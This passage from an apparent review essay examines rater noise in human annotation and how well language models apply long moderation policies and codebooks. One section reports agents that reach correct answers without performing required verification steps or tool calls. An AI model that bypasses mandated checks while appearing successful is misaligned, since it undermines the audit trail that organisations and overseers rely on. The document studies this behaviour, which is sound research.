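In the SQUID-E study, five raters each relabelled 60 frames. The correlation was 0.788 between a rater's earlier and later scores, and 0.673 between different raters. These correlations exclude level noise, because they stay the same if one rater scores everything ten points higher. Of the remaining variance, a share of about 0.673 is common to all raters. Another 0.788 − 0.673 = 0.115 is pattern noise, which is stable within a person but differs between people. The remaining 1 − 0.788 = 0.212 is occasion noise, which comes from raters disagreeing with their own earlier answers. By this estimate, occasion noise makes up nearly two thirds of the noise, excluding level noise. Five raters are too few for a precise figure, but Sanders and colleagues also conclude that some of the disagreement would remain even between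 two identical people.

The dialogue raters were less consistent. Their disagreement relative to chance, which is 1 minus alpha, was 0.558 between a rater's earlier and later labels and 0.681 between different raters. Raters therefore disagreed with their own earlier labels about four fifths as much as they disagreed with each other.

In the Estonian study, two of the three original raters scored texts again, and they agreed with each other better in the second round than either agreed with their own first scores. They might have converged on a common standard, but the result could also be regression to the mean. Gailit and colleagues had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This rule selects texts partly because someone gave them an unusual score that day, and a new score is likely to be less unusual.

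Even so, much of the two raters' earlier disagreement about the disputed texts seems to have come from how they happened to judge them the first time, not from anything permanently contentious in the texts. On their second look, they agreed about these texts roughly as well as they had about all 1,000 texts in the first round, when their scores correlated at 0.627. The third rater, who had given 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, did not return, so nobody knows whether the disputes involving that rater would have faded too.

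The Estonian raters also recorded how certain they were of each score, but their certainty was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed (a correlation of −0.09). This is a problem for any procedure that relies on reviewers to escalate items they are unsure about.

Raters can also become stricter or more lenient from one batch to the next. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two raters each label 80 items a second time, hidden among other items. One rater gave the same label as before to 61 of them, and the other to 67. The second rater marked 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a later one. The rate was flat within each batch, so this rater seems to have started the later batch with a different threshold.

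Not every task produces this much occasion noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. The raters may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. However, one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so the repeated ratings are only weak evidence that each rater was consistent.

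### Time, tiredness and the order of items

If people's judgments drift over time, raters who label an item on different days should agree less than raters who label it together. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found that agreement fell steeply as the time between labels grew. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, sorted 3,565 tweets by sentiment, and the software recorded the time of every label. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The study's version of kappa assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories, which makes these figures higher than Cohen's kappa would be but does not explain the gap between them.

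Drift might explain the lower agreement at long gaps, but so might other things. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the students had tests and assignments due, and agreement could have fallen in those weeks even without drift. Talking could also have raised agreement at the shortest gaps. The students spent roughly 9 to 20 seconds on a tweet, so three people who labelled the same one within a minute were only a few tweets apart and may have been working side by side, though they couldn't see each other's labels. Drift should also build up gradually, yet kappa was 0.80 both for gaps of up to an hour and for gaps of an hour to a day. To isolate drift, researchers would have to assign the gaps at random.

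The same records contain better evidence of tiredness. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, at about the point where these runs grew longest. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a batch with more neutral tweets would also produce longer runs. Speed is easier for a manager to monitor, but it did not help identify disagreements, because the students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disputed.

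Labels also depend on which cases the rater has just seen. One of the Estonian raters suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text too low. Similarly, a moderator who has just seen twenty threats may find an insult mild and label it differently than they otherwise would, even though nothing in the procedure justifies the difference.

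Screen layout can also shift labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), raters marked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In a version with a different question order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. When a whole team uses the same screen, an effect like this biases everyone's labels in the same direction, which no agreement coefficient will detect.

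### Training, instructions and the form of the question

Managers often respond to disagreement with more training. In Markiewicz and colleagues' project, raters attended a session on the definitions, labelled 30 dialogues each, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. After this practice, they worked faster, felt more certain of their answers and rated their own competence higher. But agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among the psychologists and communication experts it rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while the teachers, parents and teenagers did not converge.

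Nobody told these raters which of their labels were wrong, and training raters with corrections may work better. A language model trained on the second-round labels did slightly better than one trained on the first-round labels, so some of the raters' changes were probably improvements. Changes that come from learning aren't noise in the usual sense, so this project's relabelling figures somewhat overstate occasion noise.

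The wording of a category affects how consistently people apply it. Raters kept the label "flattery" about 75% of the time but kept "liking", a vaguer idea, only 41% of the time, and many replaced it with a technique that had a more concrete definition. Vague instructions therefore seem to make individual raters inconsistent, as well as leading different raters to interpret them differently.

A written rule does not always fix this. The Setswana students had a rule that a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and explicitly evaluative language is negative. Pairs of raters still disagreed 1,448 times over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, more than three times as often as over any other two labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to the indirect and ironic style of political comment in Setswana. Raters applying the rule have to decide whether language is explicitly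 evaluative, and irony makes that unclear. Neither project compared two versions of its instructions, so their results don't show how much a rewrite would have helped.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the raters and items fixed and changed the form of the question. Thirty-three graduate students scored individual chatbot replies from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same replies in pairs, choosing the better one and saying by how much. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Agreement was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43, but the raters disagreed strongly about different items in each format. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical.

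Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format, but their data support a weaker claim. Only two people rated each item, and nobody repeated a format to measure how much the set of disputed items changes when the format stays the same. With this many disputed items, two sets drawn at random would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the overlap of 0.25 is low but still better than chance. It is still a reason to doubt that the same "hard cases" will remain hard after the form is redesigned.

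### Who the raters are

Some pattern noise reflects differences between groups of raters. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content by different standards, each applying their own consistently. Munir and colleagues also found evidence that raters flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial group. Rest breaks will not remove these differences, and neither will a majority vote, since it returns the view of whichever group has more people on the panel.

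Group membership can also explain very little. In Ward and colleagues' data, the gender and world region of experts and authors accounted for less than 1% of the variance, although individual experts differed enormously. Expertise mattered more in the dialogue study, where experts agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.514 and non-experts at 0.394. That gap is partly a difference in consistency rather than outlook.

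To find out whether raters' backgrounds affect their labels, a team needs many people from each background to label the same items, preferably twice. With only two or three raters per item, the team can't tell a difference between groups from a difference between individuals.

### Judging the facts and judging the violation

Long procedures, such as Cisco's constitution, often break a violation into elements and tell the rater to check each one. This assumes that people who find the elements present will also find a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with four invented codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

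One group of participants saw an image or comment and said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of them. A second group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged each item.

People who judged the rule found fewer violations than the fact-finders did. On average, the share of participants who found a violation in an item differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was larger on contentious items. Balagopalan and colleagues also told some of the fact-finders the purpose of the judgement, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. A significant difference remained, so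 the rule-judging group's better knowledge of the context does not explain the result.

With 20 people per item, careless slips should mostly average out, and the gap ran in the same direction under all four codes. People who have to declare a violation seem to want a clearer case than people who are ticking a box. Those who had to declare a violation were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. That may be because they gave their verdict first and then chose facts to match it.

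Under the literal text of the code, the more lenient group was making errors, because a large dog breaks a code that prohibits large dogs. But "large" is itself a judgement, and an owner who wrote the code expecting people to apply it with some restraint might prefer the lenient labels. The owner has to decide how the procedure requires raters to judge. If half of a team checks each element of the rule and the other half judges the post as a whole, the team will have level noise even though everyone believes they are following the same rule.

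### Items with more than one defensible answer

Most of these studies made raters choose a single answer to each question, which can hide a rater's view that two answers would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give a model that separates this effect from error. They call a task *indeterminate* when an item can have more than one correct rating.

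The model starts with a rater's *stable response set*, meaning every label that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. For a yes-or-no question, the set may be "yes", "no" or both. A lapse of attention can then add or remove a label. Finally, the form forces the rater to choose one label from whatever remains. In symbols,

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of lapses, and F contains the probabilities of choosing each label from a response set. O is the split of labels that the organisation sees.

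Suppose 100 raters consider whether a post is harassment and nobody makes a mistake. Twenty think only "yes" is defensible, 40 think only "no" is, and 40 think both are. If 30 of those last 40 vote "no", the post gets 30 votes for "yes" and 70 for "no". On a second post, 30 raters might think only "yes" is defensible and 70 think only "no" is. The votes would be identical, although 60 raters think "yes" is defensible for the first post and only 30 do for the second.

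Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes cannot reveal the response sets, even without lapses, unless the form has an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form would need a "maybe" that raters must choose when both answers are reasonable. An organisation can also ask raters to tick every label they would defend. Either change would show which disagreements are firm and which come from raters picking between two acceptable answers.

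Guerdan and colleagues chose the error rates for their simulations, so the model is not evidence of how common lapses are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes one way to measure them.

The 2026 paper uses data from raters who explained each label and later judged whether their own explanation made sense. If a rater rejects the explanation, the label counts as an error. This test catches slips, but a rater who has misunderstood a rule will probably still approve the mistaken explanation.

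### What counts as error when the organisation wants one answer

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony stresses that noise means *unwanted* variability, since some variability is harmless or even desirable. Under a prescriptive procedure, which asks every rater to apply the organisation's standard, all three kinds of noise are unwanted. Whether a user's post stays up should not depend on who reviewed it or when. But a system can be noisy even if no rater has made a mistake.

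Occasion noise, where a rater labels the same item differently on different days, is the clearest case of error. If the rules settle the item, at least one of the labels is wrong. But if the item has two defensible answers, the rater may have followed the rules both times. Occasion noise is a defect in descriptive projects too, because the organisation wants to record the rater's opinion rather than their mood that day.

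Level noise is error only if the procedure sets the threshold. A moderator who allows a word because it seems too mild to remove is wrong if the rules list that word. If the rules only prohibit "negative" claims, a strict moderator and a lenient one could both be applying them faithfully.

Stable pattern noise is the hardest to classify because it mixes mistakes with legitimate readings. A moderator who has forgotten an exception will get the same kind of post wrong every time, which looks the same in the data as a settled point of view. The Oversight Board members who split over the fake video of the Scottish councillor also held stable, different positions, but their disagreement came from a gap in the policy.

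The relabelling studies suggest that a lot of disagreement is occasion noise. It made up more than half of the detectable disagreement in the video frames and the dialogues, which is evidence against treating every split vote as a difference in perspective. Those shares may not hold for content moderation, because none of the studies used a platform's policy. Relabelling also counts switching between two defensible answers as error, and it misses mistakes that people repeat. Repeated mistakes could be common if Willner is right that reviewers work from a rough memory of the rules.

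A team can estimate how much of its raters' disagreement is error by taking a sample of disputed items, having the same raters label them again, and asking the policy's owner to point to the passage that settles each one. If a passage settles the item, at least one rater made an error. If none does, the owner has to choose an answer and write it down, and a rater can't get the item wrong until then.

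## Whether models follow a long written procedure

A model rater receives the full procedure with every item, so it does not have to rely on memory the way Willner said human reviewers do. It can still misread a rule, overlook an exception, or label the item according to what "harassment" usually means in its training data.

### People and models with the same constitution

Berlin and Swanda tested people and models on the same constitutions, using 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test chatbots. Four human raters labelled every conversation for harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech. Berlin and Swanda compared three of these raters with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). For each category, they counted how often the members of each trio disagreed over whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

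They published rates per 1,000 conversations. The last two columns convert these to approximate numbers out of 392.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | People, number split | Models, number split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 | 5 |

Almost all of the models' lead comes from non-violent crime, where the people split on 85 more conversations than the models did. The people split on only two more for harassment and about four more for hate speech, and differences that small could easily disappear with another three people.

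The rule on piracy may explain most of those 85. Three of the four people did not flag the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", although the constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda count about 100 similar cases. If most of them split the same way, and the one person who flagged them was in the trio, this misunderstanding alone could account for the whole gap. Without that person, the same conversations would have counted as unanimous. Berlin and Swanda think the raters followed their intuition that piracy isn't really a crime. The constitution may have contributed, since one of its edge cases treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information.

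The raters still made an error, because a passage in the document answered the question, and the models mostly avoided the error. But a manager could probably have corrected it with one message to the team, so it is weak evidence that 300 lines are too many for people to apply.

Berlin and Swanda also examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent. They found two recurring human mistakes. In the first, raters filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, and did not mark it as non-violent crime, although both labels could apply. In the second, they reacted to harm on the surface, flagging death threats with no identifiable target and political criticism of public figures without working through the elements the constitution requires.

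The first mistake probably comes largely from how Cisco arranged the work. A model saw one constitution at a time and judged only that category, while people had to keep a whole set of categories in mind. A team could also give people one category at a time, but the experiment did not test this. The second mistake is a clearer failure to apply the text, and Berlin and Swanda expect that better training would reduce it.

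Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Berlin and Swanda report how well labels made with the harassment constitution matched the human ones, using a score called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, with *recall*, the share of violations that the rater caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first version of the constitution had an F1 score of 0.47, where a perfect rater scores 1. It missed 26 conversations, or 65% of those that people had labelled as harassment, and all four people had agreed on 23 of the 26. Seventeen of the misses were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. That version explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures, so the model may have missed these cases because it followed the text faithfully. A later version raised F1 to 0.65 but still missed 48%. These scores do not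 distinguish misses where the model failed to apply the rules from misses where the rules left out something people regard as harassment.

### What a detailed text changes

The paper's second experiment used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. Six models labelled each sampled conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. Disagreement fell most between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 on harassing intent, from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph to 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold drop. It fell least between Gemini and Opus on hateful content, from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

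Most of the improvement occurred on harmless conversations. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's software considered suspicious and 1,000 that it considered harmless. They then weighted the results to match real traffic, where suspicious conversations make up 0.88% for harassment. One disagreement about a harmless conversation therefore adds about 1 to the rate per 1,000, while one about a suspicious conversation adds only 0.044, so a rate of 22.9 must come mainly from harmless conversations. A rate of 0.4 corresponds to about nine disagreements among the 200 suspicious conversations and none among the 1,000 harmless ones. By the same arithmetic, Gemini and Opus still disagreed on about 16 of the 200.

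The constitution had this effect because it explicitly excludes cases such as fiction with no real target and insults aimed at a chatbot. The paragraph did not exclude these, so some models flagged them. Removing these false alarms is useful because Cisco's customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations. But the harassment constitution also requires raters to flag only when every required element is unambiguously present. This makes "no" the default answer, which increases agreement on ordinary traffic even if a model applies the finer rules badly.

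Smaller models handled the long procedure badly. Under the constitution, GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus about harassing intent in 5.9 of every 1,000 conversations, far more often than Mini did. Across all categories, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation in 93% of its disagreements with Opus. It responded to harmful keywords and missed the exclusions that followed them, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. An organisation that wants a cheap model for a long procedure should first test it on the exceptions.

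The strongest models also made plain mistakes. One user, frustrated with a coding assistant, typed a slur for disabled people. GPT-5.4 flagged it as hateful content, although the user was insulting software and the constitution requires the target to be a protected group. But Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the strongest models' 191 remaining disagreements by hand and judged most to be ambiguous. In these cases, the models cited different provisions, all of them real. In more than 20 cases, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. The models had found the relevant passages, but the document had no rule for which one took priority.

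Both experiments come from a company that sells the kind of filter these labels support, and there were only four human raters. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the constitution produced the gains. They also concede that current models may be unable to apply some constitutions faithfully as the lists of exceptions grow.

### Detailed rules on real posts

Majumdar and colleagues had reference labels for every post in ModerationBench, their Bluesky benchmark, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement. They first gave models only the label definitions, then added the reasons behind the rules, the enforcement details, or both. The full text contained 177 rules. The table shows results with the full text on 1,000 posts drawn at random from Bluesky.

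| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts. Gemini caught about two thirds of them, while Bluesky's system caught about three posts. Nearly half the posts Gemini flagged were safe according to the reference labels, whereas Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a platform that removes posts automatically might care more about precision.

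Part of the models' advantage also comes from examining every post for every label. Bluesky's software applies fixed thresholds to an image classifier's scores, and human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so a rude post that no moderator sees gets no label.

Adding enforcement details improved F1 for every model, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. The details changed few individual decisions. On the random posts, about 95% of Gemma's decisions stayed the same however much of the policy it received. But violations are so rare that removing a few dozen false alarms can greatly change precision. Cisco's exclusions had the same effect on harmless conversations.

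The higher scores show that a longer text moved models closer to the team's judgements, but they do not prove that the models applied the detailed rules. The enforcement details came partly from the documentation of Hive's image classifier, not from the rules that Bluesky's moderators use. The team members who set the reference labels worked from Bluesky's short definitions and some decision rules of their own.

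For more direct evidence, Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the passages behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma never quoted 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and another open model, Qwen 3.5, never quoted 47.5%. The models did not necessarily ignore half the policy, because it includes rules on spam, copyright and evading bans, which had little to do with posts chosen for labels such as nudity, self-harm and threats. The models also chose their quotations after giving a label, so a quotation may justify a decision without being the reason for it.

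The quotations are more useful where the two models disagreed. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two members of the team then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they agreed only weakly (kappa 0.27). As with Cisco's hard cases, the models found support for different answers in the same policy, and people reading it could not settle which answer was better.

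A model can also score well without the detailed rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini the short definitions and ten typical past decisions for each label, and it scored 0.59 on the random posts, almost the same as with the full policy. So accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is applying the written policy.

Some models barely respond to the written policy. Specialised safety training did not make Llama Guard 4 or Shieldstral better at following Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept any policy the user supplies, scored 0.13 because it flagged a third of the random posts.

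### When the document contradicts a label's familiar meaning

Political scientists use long codebooks to turn news reports into data, so they have tested rule-following more directly. In one codebook, the label depends on how far an action has gone. The correct label is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations. A rater who reacts only to the words "hunger strike" will get two of the three wrong.

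*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on this codebook. When the models were given only the names of the 15 labels, their average F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. The extra text helped much less when the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, where F1 rose from 0.893 to 0.914. Detailed rules therefore matter most for fine distinctions, which are why organisations write long procedures.

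But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording, 21.2% of the labels changed. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so an organisation that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. If the models had applied only the definitions, the order would have made no difference.

Researchers can also give a label a definition that conflicts with its usual meaning. For example, an altered codebook might attach the definition of a protest to the label "mobilize", which normally covers troop movements. A model that follows the codebook will label a hunger strike "mobilize", while a model that relies on the usual meanings of the labels will still answer "protest".

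Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on three political datasets. They shuffled the definitions among the labels in ten ways and had Mistral 7B, a small model, label 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the label's original meaning | Gave another or an invalid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
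| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

In all three datasets, the model kept the original meaning more often than it followed the document. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did somewhat better on the first two in a smaller test. It followed the new definition about a quarter of the time on those two, but never on the manifestos.

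The test that produced these poor results is harsher than ordinary work. No organisation would define "mobilize" as a protest, and a person who saw that entry might assume it was a printing error and use the sensible label. Neither study gave people the altered codebooks. In He and colleagues' version, the instructions and parts of the codebook still contained the original names, so the model received conflicting directions.

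He and colleagues also ran an easier test, with more encouraging results. They replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" and left the definitions unchanged. The models scored 0.519 with the full codebook, compared with 0.152 when they had labelled examples but no full definitions. Evidently, the models could use definitions to choose a label when its name did not suggest a different answer.

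Content moderation falls between these two tests, since "harassment" and "hate speech" have familiar meanings that only partly match a platform's definitions. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this with nine models and five collections of comments labelled for toxicity or hate speech, sometimes giving a model the definition from the wrong collection. The models responded to the text in the direction its wording implied. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, made them under-flag by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones, which covered any disruptive behaviour in a game, made them over-flag by 9 to 13 points.

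Adding the right definition, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models had got wrong without a definition. The figure fell to 20.8% when the model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong label. A team that adds paragraphs to its procedure to fix a model's errors should therefore expect many of the errors to remain.

However, the 34.8% partly reflects the reference labels. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that the labels in some collections did not closely follow those collections' definitions. In such cases, a model that followed the definition would be marked wrong.

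Casanova and colleagues also found that models reported about the same confidence with a wrong definition as with the right one, between 85% and 91% on average. Sending only low-confidence items to people would therefore not reveal that someone had pasted in an outdated policy. Asking the model to explain the concept before showing it the policy may be a better check. Models whose explanations were closer to the dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, though the correlation was moderate (0.41).

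Training a model on past decisions can also make it keep following an old policy. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of labelled texts and then repeated their shuffling test. Training increased the share of answers that kept the original meaning in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. It clearly improved adherence to the new definitions in only one combination, by 2 points.

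Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 under the new rules was 0.37. It rose to 0.74 when they relabelled the examples to match. A model can therefore switch to a revised rule at once only if the team also updates the examples, and even then it may not switch if it was trained on earlier decisions.

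These audits used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, apart from a few larger or commercial ones in the toxicity study. None was close to the strongest models now available, which may give more weight to a supplied definition. Cisco's results offer some support for this, since the stronger models applied exclusions that the smallest one missed. But these studies didn't test a leading model with a codebook that conflicted with how it would label without one, so it is unknown how closely it would follow such a codebook.

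### When the document does not settle the label

A model that disagrees with the reference label may have misapplied a clear rule, but the rule may also be unclear or the reference label wrong. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to tell these apart before an organisation starts using a model. The audit first finds the labels that a model handles worst and the labels it confuses them with. A researcher then reads five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook, and asks whether the written rules settle each one:

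- If the rules clearly support the reference label, the model made an error.
- If they clearly support the model's label, or if similar texts have different reference labels, the reference labels need attention.
- If the rules are incomplete or contradict each other, and clearer wording would fix them, the codebook has a defect.
- If an answer would need a new rule about what the category should include, the owner has to make that decision.

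The team rewrites a rule only if it has a defect, and the researcher then tests the new version on fresh texts. This stops the team from rewriting a sound rule just to raise the score.

Tai and Li tried the audit on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a later clarification applies the label whenever someone finds a body with bullet wounds. Llama 3.3 was labelling unexplained killings as assassinations, which the clarification seemed to permit. Tai and Li added a targeting condition and stated when to use the label "other". On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. They left another weak category unchanged because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so no rewording could have matched both.

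The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit. One passage classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but another allowed statements about the future to count as giving credit, so a sentence could satisfy both. Tai and Li specified that such statements are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular, and F1 for shared credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653.

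This codebook's original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion, but Tai and Li report an alpha of about 0.43 when other people applied the published text. Some of the original team's agreement probably depended on conventions that nobody had written down. A model has only the document, so an organisation that gives its manual to a model may be leaving out part of the procedure.

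Wording that helps one model can hurt another. The revisions to the violence codebook helped both Llama and Gemma. But when Tai and Li added a clarification to fix Gemma's mistakes on shared credit, Gemma's F1 for that label rose by 0.044 and Llama's fell by 0.029. This makes it harder to keep one constitution that any model can apply. It is also a reason to test revised rules on people, which Tai and Li did not do, because wording that suits one model may not make the rule clearer.

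### Procedures with several steps

Some written procedures tell the rater to look something up before deciding, such as a user's history. Researchers can check the software's records to see whether a model did this.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains written procedures for ten kinds of business work, including flagging content, and more than 1,800 tasks with simulated tools. The two types of agent tested completed only 27% and 48% of tasks on average. When the agents had many more tools than a task needed, they called a wrong one almost every time.

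Those figures are out of date. The 2026 follow-up described below cites later results on an expanded version of the benchmark, where the best agent for each kind of work succeeded on 57% to 100% of tasks. The procedures are also short. The one for content flagging is 850 tokens, or roughly 650 words, so the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out steps in order more than whether it can follow a long procedure.

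*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used the expanded benchmark to compare two ways of giving a model its instructions. The model either received the whole procedure at the start or received one step at a time from a server, which waited for the model to report a result before releasing the next step. The comparison covered 15,475 trials with four open models.

With the whole procedure in the prompt, models sometimes reached the right answer without carrying out the required steps. This happened in 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials, but it was much more common in a procedure for verifying business customers, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came without the required checks. A score based on final answers would count all of these as successes, though a bank that must be able to show it checked a customer could not accept them.

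Giving models one step at a time cut these cases to 0.2% or 0.3% of trials. The share of trials in which a model used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%. Some of this improvement follows from the design, since a model cannot skip ahead to a step it has not seen. The 50% threshold is also lenient. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the stronger models did slightly worse when given one step at a time.

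The method helped the weakest model most. Its share of answers that were both correct and backed by the procedure rose by 6.5 percentage points, while the stronger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of accuracy. A model that sees only the current step cannot use a later instruction to notice that an earlier one was wrong. Schabert, who works for Amazon Web Services, and Peters say that having a record of each step justifies the loss of accuracy.

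The wording of the procedures mattered more than how they were delivered. Rewriting them to specify the exact tool for each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle edge cases raised one model's success rate from 61% to 83%. Adding words like "MUST" and "SHOULD" without those details made almost no difference. But the clearer text also made it easier for that model to infer results without calling the tools, and the share of its correct answers that bypassed the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

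A moderation label usually doesn't show which steps the model followed. Under the harassment constitution, the model should check for a real target, then hostile intent, then targeting behaviour, but it can return "yes" without having considered all three. An organisation could ask the model about each element separately and combine the answers with ordinary software. He and colleagues report that an older system of this kind, which asks a language model a fixed series of small questions, scored 0.824 on their political codebook, while their models scored 0.633 when given the whole text. Telling those models to reason step by step lowered their score to 0.477.

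Splitting the decision could also change how strict the labels are. In the experiment with dress codes and school meals, people who only checked for features found more violations than people who judged the rule as a whole. Whether models show the same gap is unknown, so a policy team should compare both methods on the same items before choosing one.

### Why limits on written output are a different test

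Researchers also study how many instructions a model can follow at once. In a typical test, the model must write something that meets a list of conditions, such as a maximum length, required words and a certain format. Results from such tests can make a 177-rule policy seem impossible for a model to follow. Schabert and Peters cite a 2025 benchmark, AgentIF, in which even the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly.

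Most rules in a moderation policy have no bearing on any particular post, so adding a rule about copyright does not make a post about self-harm much harder to label. If three of the 177 rules matter, a model that applies each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three right 86% of the time. A writing task with many conditions is harder because every condition applies to the same output, and one failure spoils it. At the same rate, a model will meet all of 20 conditions only 36% of the time.

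A rater faces the different problem of finding the three rules that matter and recognising when an exception applies. A model given conditions on its writing can mostly skip this step, because it knows that all of them apply. In AgentIF's conditional instructions, many failures came from misjudging whether the condition was met, not from carrying out the action. GPT-5.4 Nano made a similar mistake when it saw a harmful word and missed the exclusion that followed.

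The number of instructions a model obeys is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform as a rater. A policy team would learn more by testing the model on pairs of posts that differ only in the fact an exception depends on, such as the same insult aimed at a person and at a chatbot. If the model gives both posts the same label, it is not applying the exception, even if it labels ordinary posts accurately.

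## How much a model's labels vary between runs, prompts and versions

A model may apply an exception correctly in one run and miss it in the next, or miss it after someone rewords the prompt. Labels can also change when an organisation switches to another model, or moves to a newer version because the old one is no longer available. Labels may be stable in one of these situations and erratic in another, so calling a model consistent means little unless it is clear what changed between one label and the next.

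### Running the same prompt again

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the software picks one. At a temperature of 1, the software picks at random according to these probabilities, so a model that gives "violation" a probability of 0.7 returns that label in about 70% of runs. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the label should be the same every time.

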